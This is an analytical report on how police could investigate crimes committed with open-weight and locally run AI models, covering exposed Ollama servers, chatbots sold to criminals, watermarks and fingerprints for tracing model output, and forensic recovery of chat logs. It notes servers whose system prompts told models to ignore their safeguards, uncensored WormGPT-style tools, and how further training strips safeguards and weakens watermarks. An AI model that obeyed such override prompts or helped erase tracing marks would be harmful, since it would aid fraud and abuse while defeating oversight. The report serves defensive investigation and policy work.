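These methods work only if police already suspect the customer and act while the machine still exists. A customer can rent a machine for an evening and delete it afterwards. Some cloud companies also offer machines that encrypt their working memory so that the company can't read it, which would make the Dutch technique much harder.

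Account records would often be easier to get, but their value depends on how carefully the company checks its customers. Renting hardware for one of the largest models costs £31,000 or more a month, which is hard to pay without leaving a financial trail. Hardware for a small model costs far less, so a criminal could more easily pay with a stolen card or use someone else's account.

Inference providers often rent their processors too. A request may then pass through one company's equipment and software run by another. Police who want the text of a request should normally start with the inference provider.

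### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama is a free program for running models locally. By default it accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but changing one setting opens it to anyone on the internet. Some owners do this without adding a password.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, describes a search for these servers by the security company SentinelOne and Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days they made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and accounted for three-quarters of all observations.

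The researchers could query an open server to find out which models it had and what they could do. Sometimes they could also read the system prompt, the owner's standing instructions to the model. At least 201 servers, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard prompt that told the model to ignore its safeguards.

A Reuters report republished by Carrier Management gave a larger figure, 7.5%. The researchers could read the system prompts of roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. That is a little under 2% of all the models observed, and it is not a share of the 175,108 servers. The share among models whose prompts were hidden could be higher or lower.

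A system prompt also shows only how the owner set up the model, not what anyone asked it. The scan surveyed equipment and did not count crimes.

Most of the owners were probably careless, and the greater risk comes from strangers who use their servers. A criminal could use an open server to write thousands of scam messages while the owner paid for the electricity. Nearly half the servers also had models that could use other software, so an intruder might be able to make those models act on other systems. Attacks sent this way would seem to come from the owner's home or office.

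For police, such a server is less useful than a commercial provider. The owner could hand over any logs, which might show the internet address the stranger connected from, but if the server kept none, nobody else would have the text. The owner can also be hard to find. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for up to 19% of the servers. If the server is on a rented machine, the rental company can at least identify its customer and shut the machine down.

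### Chatbots sold to criminals

A chatbot sold to criminals by subscription is the closest equivalent to an encrypted phone network, because it has a central server, an operator and paying customers. Customers' requests have to reach the server in a form that the model can read, so police who seized or secretly copied the server might not need to hack anyone's phone or computer. They could also run the service themselves, as they ran Hansa, but this would raise the same legal problems as an AI version of ANOM.

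Police might also be able to approach the seller's supplier. Xanthorox, for example, relied on commercial hosted models. The companies behind those models could see requests from the seller's accounts, although they might not know who the seller's customers were. They could also close the accounts without waiting for the police.

Customers of these services would also make better suspects than people who download a popular model, because they have paid for something advertised for fraud or hacking. A few, though, will be journalists or security researchers.

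But criminals do not need a seller to get a similar tool. 10a Labs found 1,643 public programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It used an AI model to classify them, which labeled 411 (25%) explicitly malicious, but nobody checked those labels against human judgment. One programmer published two hacking chatbots based on Dolphin, including one advertised as a malware generator. Another program was a clone of WormGPT, a chatbot originally sold to criminals, and used Venice's service or its commissioned model.

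Anyone who downloads such a program and runs the model at home has no subscription and no seller's server for police to find. Someone who uses the same program with Venice's service sends every request to a company, so police might be able to read those requests but not the home user's.

Some programs run as chatbots on the messaging service Telegram. 10a Labs counted 110 programs that mentioned Telegram. Chatbots are easier for people without technical skills to use, but they reintroduce a central point, because users' messages pass through both Telegram and the chatbot operator's machine. Telegram does not use end-to-end encryption for conversations with bots.

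Sellers of image models leave commercial records too. Wang and colleagues traced 668 models, mostly for pornography and copyrighted characters, to one operation that made models to order. It took requests through a Google form and showed 914 completed commissions in a shared Google document. Other makers took payment through services such as Patreon and Ko-fi. If someone ran a similar business making models of real women or children, police could ask those companies for the seller's account details and payment records.

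Closing a service could give police its customer records, but the seller or a rival could put the same open-weight model on another server. Similarly, many booter services soon returned under new web addresses after being shut down.

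## Tracing harmful output back to a model

Nobody can watch a model running on a private machine, but its output often leaves that machine. A victim keeps a phishing message, a company finds malicious code on its network, a moderator removes an image, or someone records a call made with a cloned voice. Investigators can then look for evidence of which model produced the output. Some developers build in a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies output from their model. Without one, investigators can compare the output with patterns typical of known models.

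### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to them. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a way to bias that choice without readers noticing:

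1. Before each token, the software combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The split looks random and changes whenever the preceding token changes.
2. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about seven.
3. The model picks a token as usual. It can still choose a red one, and will when no green token fits.
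4. Later, someone with the key rebuilds the lists for a suspicious text and counts the green tokens.

Someone writing without the key has no idea which tokens are green, so an ordinary text should contain them in roughly the same proportion as the vocabulary does. Let γ be the green share of the vocabulary, T the number of tokens in the text and G the number of green ones. In unmarked text G follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a weighted coin, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) explains. The test measures how far G lies above its expected value, in standard deviations:

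z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and a 200-token email contains 80 green tokens. An unmarked email of that length would contain 50 on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so z = (80 − 50) / 6.1 = 4.9. Fewer than one unmarked text in 100,000 would score that high.

A 40-token phishing message with the same proportion of green tokens would have 16 of them, where 10 were expected. Its z is only 2.2, and about one unmarked message in 40 would reach that by chance. With 40% green tokens, a text needs about 134 tokens to reach z = 4. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* uses that threshold, at which the chance of a false alarm is about 3 in 100,000. That chance is small for a single suspicious letter, but a platform that tested a million unmarked messages would wrongly flag about 30.

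Light editing does not remove the watermark from a long text. In a 1,000-token text where every token is green and half the vocabulary is green, changing 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, because each change can affect both that token and the green list for the next one. The remaining 600 green tokens still give z = 6.3.

Computer code is harder to watermark than prose, because after "for (i = 0;" a programmer has few sensible ways to continue, and the watermark's bonus can't change a choice that is already settled. Malicious code therefore tends to carry a weaker signal than a fraudulent letter of the same length.

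The test also requires the key, which the developer normally keeps secret. Anthropic has announced that its models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, a Google watermark that also uses a key to bias word choice. Desyatirikov (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026) tried to confirm this from outside the company by repeatedly asking Claude models to copy a sentence and then choose one of four words. A watermark should make the preferred word depend on the text just before it.

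Ten versions of a published test did not find the pattern a watermark would leave in Claude Fable's output. A redesigned test found such a pattern in Fable's output but not in that of two older Claude models, which Anthropic listed as unwatermarked at the time. But the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance, because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the different texts. An unwatermarked Qwen model also produced a pattern of similar size. After Anthropic watermarked the older models, one of them developed the same pattern as Fable, so a watermark is the most likely explanation. Even so, police would need Anthropic's help to test a letter for this watermark.

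### Putting the mark in the weights

A hosted provider can add the bonus in software that runs alongside the model, but someone running a model locally chooses the software and can leave that step out. As Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, the mark therefore has to be in the weights, so that the model produces the right words more often whatever program runs it.

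Developers can build a watermark into a model's weights in several ways. In distillation, they train the model to imitate a watermarked copy of itself until it picks the tokens the watermark favors unaided. GaussMark adds small random changes to some of the weights, and developers can later test a text for statistical traces of those changes.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) watermarks a model by changing only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. The changed layer uses the internal state to choose which lists get a bonus, from a limited number of green lists prepared in advance. Passages with similar meanings tend to activate the same lists, which helps the watermark survive rewording. After another model paraphrased the texts, the detector still caught 91% of those from Llama-2-7B and 79% of those from Mistral-7B, with a false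 alarm rate of 1%.

Their detector compares two models instead of counting green tokens. For each token x in the text, it takes the probability that the marked model would have chosen it and the probability that the original would have, and averages the logarithm of their ratio:

score = (1/T) × Σ log(p_marked(x) / p_original(x))

If the marked model gives a token a probability of 12% and the original gives it 10%, that token adds log(12/10), or about 0.18, to the total. Tokens that are less likely under the marked model than under the original subtract from it. A clearly positive average suggests that the marked model wrote the text.

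OpenStamp requires the developer to keep the original weights private, because anyone with both the original and marked weights could subtract one from the other and recover the mark. It therefore can't be used for a model whose unmarked weights are already public. The detector also has no single false alarm rate, because its typical score on unmarked text depends on who or what wrote the text. A threshold that works well on one model's output may be wrong for human writing, which matters if prosecutors want to give a jury a false alarm rate.

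### What survives compression and further training

People rarely leave an open-weight model unchanged. They compress it to fit a smaller computer, delete some of its weights (pruning), train it further on new examples, or combine its weights with another model's (merging). A mark meant to trace output back to the model is of little use to investigators if these ordinary changes destroy it.

Two recent studies tested whether watermarks survive changes to open-weight models. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) tested OpenStamp on texts of only 64 tokens, counting a text as marked if it was at least 100 times likelier under the marked model than under the original. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) tested distilled watermarks and GaussMark, with the detection threshold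 set to give 1% false alarms.

| Model and mark | Change | Detected before | Detected after | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, OpenStamp | Compression to 8 bits | 94.8% | 94.8% | 0 of 500 texts | Shekhar and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B, OpenStamp | 30% of weights pruned | 94.8% | 90.8% | 0 of 500 texts | Shekhar and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B, OpenStamp | 500 steps of further training | 94.8% | 28.8% | 0 of 500 texts | Shekhar and colleagues |
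| Mistral-7B, OpenStamp | Compression to 8 bits | 85.4% | 86.0% | 0 of 500 texts | Shekhar and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B, OpenStamp | 30% of weights pruned | 85.4% | 85.6% | 0 of 500 texts | Shekhar and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B, OpenStamp | 500 steps of further training | 85.4% | 11.6% | 0 of 500 texts | Shekhar and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled mark | Further training, tested on the subject of that training | About 98% | 15–25% | Set at 1% | Scharff and colleagues |
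| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled mark | Further training, tested on other subjects | About 98% | 28–40% | Set at 1% | Scharff and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GaussMark | Equal merge with the unmarked original | About 89% | About 34% | Set at 1% | Scharff and colleagues |

Compressing a model does little harm to its watermark. Bakshi and colleagues found this at four bits per parameter, which lets a laptop hold a model with 20 billion parameters. A home user who compresses a watermarked model would therefore probably still produce watermarked text.

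Further training, one of the main ways people remove a model's safeguards or adapt it to a crime, does much more damage. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a similar decline for another method. When LLaMA-3-8B was trained further on mathematics, the method's detector caught 43% of texts after 300 steps and 17% after 1,500, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The older methods in the comparison caught at most 22% and 8%.

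The low figures somewhat overstate how much of the signal was lost. After the further training, Shekhar and colleagues' detector still gave a marked text a higher score than an unmarked one 97.5% of the time for Llama and 93% for Mistral. The signal was still present, but too weak to pass a strict threshold in a short text. A lower threshold or a longer text would catch more, although a lower threshold would also raise the risk of attributing a text to the wrong model. The detector raised no false alarms on the 500 unmarked texts, but these all came from the original models, so the result does not show whether it would flag emails written by people.

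Detection also depends on what the altered model writes. When Bakshi and colleagues trained a marked Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, they could still detect every news-style text but only 70% of its answers to instructions. A phishing email written on request is probably closer to an answer to an instruction.

Developers may be able to make watermarks more robust. Scharff and colleagues simulated merging during training, which raised detection after one type of merge by 25 percentage points on average. *MarkTune* (2025) reports an improved version of GaussMark whose marks are almost as detectable as those added during generation. But these methods help only with models whose developers use them. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open language model families of 2025, and for several image and video generators popular with makers of deepfakes.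 None of the reports mentioned watermarks or other ways of tracing a model. Some developers may use them without saying so, but police could not test for a mark they did not know about.

### Recognising an unmarked model by its style

Models also differ in the words, sentence patterns and layout they use most. For *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) gave 799 prompts to eight models from different developers, including Llama, Qwen, Claude and GPT-4.1, and trained a program to identify which model wrote each answer. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. It was still right 56% of the time after another model reworded the answers and the researchers removed formatting and punctuation.

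The program had more trouble telling related models apart. It was right 61% to 72% of the time on pairs of Llama models, where chance is 50%. An investigator might therefore suspect from a text's style that it came from a Llama model, but be unable to tell reliably which one.

Accuracy in a real case would probably be lower. The program had to choose one of the eight models, so it would have assigned text from any other model, or from a person, to one of them. An investigator does not start with a complete list of candidates, and thousands of altered models are in circulation. An 81% success rate could help police decide which company to ask first, but it would be weak evidence in court.

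### Fingerprints that link one model to another

Investigators sometimes have the model itself, perhaps from a website that distributes it or from a suspect's computer. A model fingerprint can then help show which model it derives from, even if someone has renamed and altered it.

Developers can fingerprint a model by training it to answer certain secret questions in a distinctive way. An investigator can then ask a suspect model those questions and check for the expected answers. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) reports recovering its planted fingerprint in every test after further training, and never finding it in models without one. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), fingerprints survived compression, and most survived further training.

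These results are much better than those for watermarks, probably because the task is easier. The investigator can choose the questions and ask as many as necessary, whereas a watermark has to show up in whatever text the offender produced. But a planted fingerprint doesn't help when police have a phishing email and no access to the model.

Other fingerprints use features the model already has, so the developer does not need to prepare anything. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) asks a model 250 fixed questions and lists the words that are most prominent in its later layers. It compares two models by dividing the number of words their lists share by the number that appear in either list, so identical lists score 1.

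For five models trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1, the method always ranked the true parent first or second among the candidates, but the reported average rank of 1.8 means the parent came first only once. Independently trained models that had learned from the same data scored 0.48 on average, higher than the 0.39 for models that shared a parent. Two models can therefore score high because their training data is similar, even if neither derives from the other.

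Compression also weakens this fingerprint. A model compressed to four bits scored 0.82 to 0.85 for similarity to its original, while the most similar pair of different models scored 0.81. *SIF* (2026) tested a different fingerprint on a model that answers questions about images, and the match rate was 0.89 at eight bits and 0.49 at four.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports a more stable method, which compares how two models process the same input. Its similarity scores stayed close to 1 after further training and changed little after pruning. Merged models remain hard to trace for the field in general because they have more than one parent. Casper and colleagues add that tracing the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of pairwise comparisons. Police with one suspicious file and a short list of possible parents would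 need far fewer.

### Images and cloned voices

An image watermark can work on the same principle as the green tokens. Many image generators first build a picture in compressed form, which a component called the decoder turns into pixels. A developer can train the decoder to hide the same short message in every picture as a pattern too faint to see.

Suppose the message is 48 bits long. A detection program extracts 48 bits from any picture, marked or not. With an unmarked picture, each bit has an even chance of matching the message, so about 24 should match. Forty-two or more would match in only about one in 20 million unmarked pictures, so an investigator can accept a few damaged bits and still be confident that a picture is marked.

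It is unclear whether the mark survives when people alter the model. According to Mai and colleagues, research is mixed on whether further training removes image watermarks. This matters especially for abuse images, because offenders commonly adapt generators with small add-on files. Fingerprints for image generators are less developed than those for language models. Researchers have shown that an early technique was unreliable and easy to defeat, and nobody has tested the newer ones at scale.

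Image files can also contain metadata, such as the name of the program that made them. Metadata is easier to read than a watermark but also easier to lose, and Mai and colleagues say offenders commonly remove it.

Developers can hide a similar signal in synthetic speech. In a cloned-voice fraud, it would help only if someone had recorded the call, and many victims will have only their memory of the conversation. Phone networks also compress speech, which could damage a faint signal.

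### What a match gives an investigator

A successful match identifies a model, and sometimes the version if the developer gave each release its own key or fingerprint. If the model is hosted, the match could lead police to a person, because the provider may be able to find the conversation in its records and identify the account. A match to a local model leads them to a developer who never saw the request and whose model may have been downloaded millions of times.

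Developers usually publish one identical file, which other people then repost. A developer could instead put a different mark in every copy and record who downloaded it, but the mark would identify only the first person to download that copy.

A match is more useful when the model is rare. Modarres and colleagues could distinguish a base model from fine-tuned versions of it, so the output of an unusual fine-tuned model might have a recognisable style. If that style appeared in three fraud campaigns, police might link the campaigns before they had a suspect. If the model was available from only one forum, they would also know to look for suspects there.

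Investigations in 2025 and 2026 still depended heavily on other evidence. The style of the attack program that Google studied pointed to an AI model but not to a particular one. Investigators could link the PROMPTSTEAL malware to open models because it contacted Hugging Face, and Anthropic and OpenAI relied on their own account records. None of these cases involved tracing output to a model on a private machine. Abuse images are also hard to trace because, as Mai and colleagues note, people who share them rarely disclose how they made them.

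Attribution may be most useful once police have a suspect. It can help show that someone made an image rather than just downloaded it, which can affect the charge. In England and Wales, for instance, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent.

A watermark alone cannot show that a suspect made an image, because a downloaded image carries the same mark as one the suspect made with the same model. The proportion of marked images is more informative. If one generator made 20% of the abuse images in circulation, a collection of 500 downloaded from many sources should include about 100 with its mark. If 480 have it, and police find that generator on the suspect's computer, the suspect probably made most of them. The defence could still argue that the suspect downloaded the whole collection from one prolific maker, so prosecutors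 would need other evidence from the computer to rule that out.

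## Investigating a suspect's own machine

When someone runs a model entirely on their own computer, that computer usually holds the only record of what they asked the model. Police can seize and examine the machine, or hack into it while the suspect is still using it. Both methods require police to know whose machine to target, so the investigation has to start with something other than the model.

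### Suspicion has to come from somewhere else

In an invented case, a woman receives affectionate emails from a stranger for two months and sends him £8,000. Her bank traces the money to an account, which police use to find a name and an address. Detectives have no evidence yet that AI was involved. They get a search warrant, seize a laptop and find the emails among the saved conversations of a chatbot running on it, along with drafts addressed to thirty other people.

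The lead could also be an informant, malicious code on a company's network, or the account that uploaded an illegal image model. Any of these leaves fewer innocent people to test, so a positive result is much more likely to be correct than in a mass search. When the illustrative test was applied to all of a popular model's users, less than 1% of its positive results were correct. If other evidence had narrowed the search to ten people, one of whom was guilty, a positive result would be correct 91% of the time.

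Police have no lead on someone who is still planning a crime and has not yet harmed, paid or told anyone. A company hosting the model might have noticed the planning.

### What the software leaves on the disk

Two forensic studies have tested what investigators can recover. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, set up clean Windows and Linux systems with three popular programs for running models, entered ten scripted prompts in each program, shut the systems down normally and searched copies of the disks.

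LM Studio, which has a chat window like ChatGPT's, had saved all ten prompts and answers, with the times, the model's name and its settings. Ollama had saved all ten prompts typed at its command line to a file, but not the answers. That file did not include prompts that other programs sent to Ollama. With llama.cpp, the engine inside both of the others, Murtuza recovered every prompt in one mode and none in another.

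Besides conversations, LM Studio stored on the disks copies of files the user had uploaded and text it had extracted from documents. Model files usually share a standard format that records the model's type, size and degree of compression, so an investigator can check whether a suspect had a model that could have generated a particular text.

In *LangurTrace*, Jeong, Lee and Park (2025) tested six programs on Windows 11 and recovered everything the user had left in place. They also deleted some of the models, chats and files through each program's menus, as an ordinary user might, and looked again.

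| Program | Deleted models whose download they could still trace | Deleted chats recovered | Deleted uploads recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 5 of 5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Chatbox | Not tested | 29 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| LM Studio | 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Msty | 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Jan | 5 of 5 | 50 of 50 | Not tested |
| GPT4All | 0 of 5 | 0 of 50 | Not reported |

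The differences come from ordinary design choices. For example, Jan wrote detailed logs that repeated the conversations, and Chatbox made backup copies of its main file from time to time. The zeros are minimums, because Jeong and colleagues did not try standard recovery methods such as examining the computer's memory or older snapshots that Windows can keep. Murtuza expects LM Studio's deleted chats to be highly recoverable because the files have a regular structure.

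A download record shows that the suspect obtained a model. LM Studio's record includes the web address the model came from, so police can fetch an identical copy. The record's value as evidence depends on the model. An add-on made to produce abuse images of one child is nearly enough to prove the case by itself, but an ordinary model on a fraud suspect's laptop means very little, since millions of people have the same file.

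Jeong and colleagues also found saved keys, the codes a program uses to log in to a company's hosted model. The app Jan wrote them to its log unencrypted. Police who find such a key can ask the company for the account's records, so searching a machine used for local models may lead them to further evidence held by a provider.

Both studies had advantages that police often lack. The researchers worked on their own machines, with full access, and Murtuza assumes a suspect who has not encrypted the disk. Police may be unable to break the encryption on a suspect's disk, as French investigators found when they cracked only about one in eight of the keys to EncroChat customers' notes. In the UK, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets police order a suspect to disclose a password, and refusing is an offence, but a suspect who expects a long sentence for what is on the disk may prefer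 the shorter one for refusing.

The results also go out of date quickly. Both studies tested versions from 2025, and LM Studio has already changed where it stores model information at least once.

### What disappears when the machine is switched off

Some conversations never reach the disk but remain for a time in working memory. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, put a random code in each prompt they sent to a local model and searched the computer's memory for it. After a single answer, they found 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt. After 12 users had taken turns on the same running program, prompts from 11 of them were still in memory. Leaving the program idle for ten seconds made no difference, but once it had stopped, they found no prompts in the parts of memory they examined.

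Ibrahim and colleagues also found that LM Studio, in its default configuration, had logged prompts on the disk, where they remained readable days later. Ollama had not kept any. Murtuza did recover prompts from Ollama, probably because Murtuza typed them at the command line, while Ibrahim and colleagues sent theirs from another program.

Officers who find a model running should copy the computer's memory before they turn anything off, since it may hold the only record of how the model was used. Timing also matters when the disk is encrypted, because it is readable while its owner is logged in. In 2013, FBI agents arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the original Silk Road drug market, in a public library and took his laptop while it was unlocked.

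### Which UK powers fit

RUSI urged the UK in September 2026 to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before serious criminals use the models routinely. It argued, in part, that police need the guidance, working relationships and technical skill in place beforehand. Several existing powers are of little use unless a company carries or stores the suspect's data.

| Power | What it gives police | Use against an offline model |
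|---|---|---|
| Search warrant | The computer itself | Works once police have an address, but the suspect finds out |
| Targeted equipment interference | Secret access to a device | Works if police can get software, or a person, to the machine |
| Communications data | Who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said | May show a visit to a download site |
| Interception | The content of messages in transmission | Normally nothing to intercept |
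| Technical capability notice | A company that stays able to help with warrants | No company holds the conversations |

Equipment interference is the closest fit among the covert powers. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a warrant can authorise interference with equipment to obtain communications, data about the equipment, or "any other information", so police don't have to decide whether a question typed to a chatbot is a communication. The Act also covers monitoring a person's "other activities", which should include using a program.

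For most police forces, a chief officer issues the warrant. The officer must consider it necessary to prevent or detect serious crime and proportionate to its aim. A Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees these powers, must also approve the decision, though in urgent cases the approval can come afterwards. The Act counts a crime as serious if a first offender could expect at least three years in prison, or if it involves violence, substantial financial gain or a large group with a common purpose. A romance fraud with thirty victims would probably qualify, but one abusive letter would not. Police investigating the letter could still seize the computer under an ordinary search warrant.

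An equipment interference warrant can authorise police to capture stored messages but not messages in transmission, which could limit live monitoring. The English EncroChat appeals depended on that distinction. The restriction shouldn't affect requests to a local model, since they cross no telephone or internet line. But Ollama works as a small server, and the chat window sends it messages through the computer's own network interface, so a defence lawyer could argue that software reading them there was intercepting them. The argument looks weak, and police could avoid it by copying the saved conversation instead, but uncertainty over technical details like this supports RUSI's call for clarity.

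The practical obstacle is larger than the legal one. EncroChat's phones all contacted the same update server, so one attack reached tens of thousands of them. To get into a single computer, police have to find a weakness in that machine, and if it never goes online, someone has to get to it in person. Each warrant could take weeks of specialist work, which police can justify for a suspected murder plot or major fraud but not for much else.

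According to an independent review that the UK government published in 2023, developments in technology, including AI, are likely to require replacing the Act completely for the 2030s.

### What an order to Apple can reach

A technical capability notice is an order from the Home Secretary that requires a company to maintain the ability to carry out warrants. The British government gave Apple one about iCloud, its online storage service. Apple had introduced Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the encryption keys on customers' devices, so Apple cannot read the files it stores even when a court asks for them. Apple withdrew the option in Britain in February 2025, after receiving the notice.

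Ministers would not say whether the notice existed. On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that it did, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). Apple had brought one of the cases, and the others came from two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, and two individuals. According to *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026), the judges found that confirming the notice would tell the country's adversaries nothing they could not learn elsewhere. The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027.

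The notice had an effect because Apple stores the files and decides how its service protects them. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control over copies people have already downloaded, so an order could affect only its future releases.

The government could instead send these notices to the companies behind chat programs, which could in principle add a reporting function to their next version. But the notices are mainly for telecommunications operators, and it is doubtful whether a company whose product works offline counts as one. Even if it does, volunteers develop llama.cpp and publish its source code, so anyone could build a version without the reporting function.

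The Apple notice might still help with local models if a suspect's computer copies its files to iCloud. The saved conversations may be among those files, and without Advanced Data Protection Apple can give them to police under a warrant.

### Offences of having the tool

Police may not need a suspect's conversations with a model if possessing the model is itself a crime, as it can be for image generators under the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Mai and colleagues point out that the Serious Crime Act 2015 already covers manuals for producing child abuse images, including with AI.

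Because the 2026 child abuse offence depends on what someone made the program for, it protects people who own general-purpose image models, many of which can produce sexual images with no special training. But that purpose is difficult for prosecutors to prove when police seize a drive that holds a model and little else. Mai and colleagues expect cases to depend on context, such as where the model circulated, how its maker advertised it, and the prompts and file names found beside it. The forensic studies recovered most of these kinds of traces, so a saved chat history could matter more than any analysis of the weights.

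Where there is no context, investigators have to examine the model itself. They could test whether its maker trained it on known abuse images. Such tests work better on small add-on files than on large models, because a file trained on a few dozen pictures tends to memorise them, but the tests still do not consistently reach the very low false alarm rates a criminal court would want. Training programs also write their settings into the add-on. One study found that the settings of sexually explicit add-ons differed from those of others, but nobody has shown that this difference reliably indicates an illegal purpose.

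The tool may also be split across several files. Suppose a drive contains an ordinary photo-editing model and an add-on that reproduces one woman's face. They can make intimate images of her only when used together. The editing model has innocent uses and the add-on could too, so a charge about either file would depend on proving what the owner meant to do with both.

American states have tried different wordings. Texas prohibits developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse images, so a defendant could respond by pointing to any other use. Tennessee's law depends on what the tool was designed for. Minnesota prohibits anyone who controls a website or program from letting users undress a real person in a picture, whatever its stated purpose. Prosecutors there don't have to prove intent, but the law exempts services that require substantial skill from the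 user, which might cover someone who assembles models at home.

In England and Wales, the 2026 Act will let the government authorise organisations to test whether AI systems can produce such material, but the scheme is not yet running. Until it is, people who develop detection methods mostly have to test them on legal substitutes, so an expert witness may be unable to say how often a method is wrong about real material.

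No special offence of this kind covers text models, but general laws may. The Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to possess any article for use in fraud, and it counts programs and data as articles, which would include a weights file. Prosecutors would have to show that the owner kept the file for fraud, and having a general-purpose model is little evidence of that without other evidence, such as fraudulent letters.

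### How a defendant could contest the evidence

A warrant against one suspect avoids the main objection to the EncroChat operation, which is that police copied every user's messages. Police can base their suspicion on a bank record or an informant's information about that person, so they don't have to argue that owning a particular phone or downloading a particular model is grounds for suspicion.

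The defence can still dispute who was at the keyboard. Families and flatmates share computers, and a local model usually has no account or login. LM Studio's files record when each conversation began, and police can compare that time with the location of the suspect's phone. In the invented fraud case, a conversation that began while the suspect's phone was at work 40 miles away would help the defence.

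The text's authenticity is easier to check after a seizure than after a hack. Investigators copy the disk and calculate a hash, a short number that changes if anything on the copy changes. The defence's expert can then search the same copy, whereas EncroChat defendants could not search the raw data. But the hash does not show what happened before the seizure, and anyone with access to the computer could have edited the conversation files, which are plain text.

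Evidence from hacking is weaker than evidence from a seized machine, because software that can read a suspect's files may also be able to change them. If police keep the method secret, the defence has to take their word that the software changed nothing. It is safer for police to use hacking to learn what the suspect is doing, then rely on a seized disk in court. Even then, the defence will ask what the police software did to the disk before the seizure.

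Unlike phone messages, a saved chatbot conversation is partly written by a program, and the most incriminating sentences may be the program's. A user who asks a vague question about a medicine could get a detailed answer about fatal doses. Prosecutors need both sides of the exchange to show what the user wanted, but with Ollama they might have only the user's side. An incriminating question may also come from someone writing a novel. Police could look for the deliveries that traffickers arranged on EncroChat, whereas a conversation with a model may lead to nothing outside the computer.

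### The case against more device hacking

Civil-liberties groups object to the Apple notice mainly because of its reach. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British campaign group, said the notice exposed billions of private messages and photos to surveillance and hacking, and accused the government of "pursuing a cyber attack against its own population". Most of the affected Apple customers are not suspected of anything. Hacking one suspect's laptop is very different, but opponents have good reasons to worry that hacking would not stay limited to individual suspects.

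Under section 101 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a "targeted" warrant can cover the equipment of one person or a group, or equipment that "may be" used for a particular activity. The National Crime Agency's EncroChat warrant, which covered thousands of phones, was a targeted one. Read literally, the section might allow a warrant for every computer that may be running a particular uncensored model.

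A search of this kind can also expose much that is unrelated to the investigation. Murtuza compares a person's chatbot history to a private diary, and a detective looking for scam letters may read about an illness or a failing marriage. Murtuza concludes that warrants for such material must be specific. The search can also intrude on people who are not the target, and on a family computer it nearly always will. The UK government's *Equipment Interference Code of Practice* (2025) deals separately with this "collateral intrusion", and the Scottish Government's *Equipment interference code of practice* tells officers to weigh it as well.

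Hacking also depends on flaws in widely used software. An agency that wants to keep using a flaw has a reason not to report it, which leaves other people's computers open to criminals who find it too. Not every hack carries this risk. If Duncan Campbell's account is right, the EncroChat attack used a flaw that was already public, and the phones were vulnerable because nobody had patched them.

In its response to the Apple ruling, the government says that a judge can already authorise police to enter a criminal's home, open a parcel or search a car, and that the same should apply online. It adds that the powers have strict safeguards, and that elected governments and independent judges should make these decisions instead of technology companies.

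The comparison with a house search is persuasive for one suspect's computer, because police have evidence about a person, a judge checks it, and they search that person's property. It is much less persuasive for the Apple notice, which changed the protection available to every customer in Britain. It would fail for a warrant covering everyone who might be running a model, since nearly all of them would have done nothing wrong. A Judicial Commissioner ought to refuse such a warrant as disproportionate, but the section does not rule it out, and the government's case would be stronger if it did.
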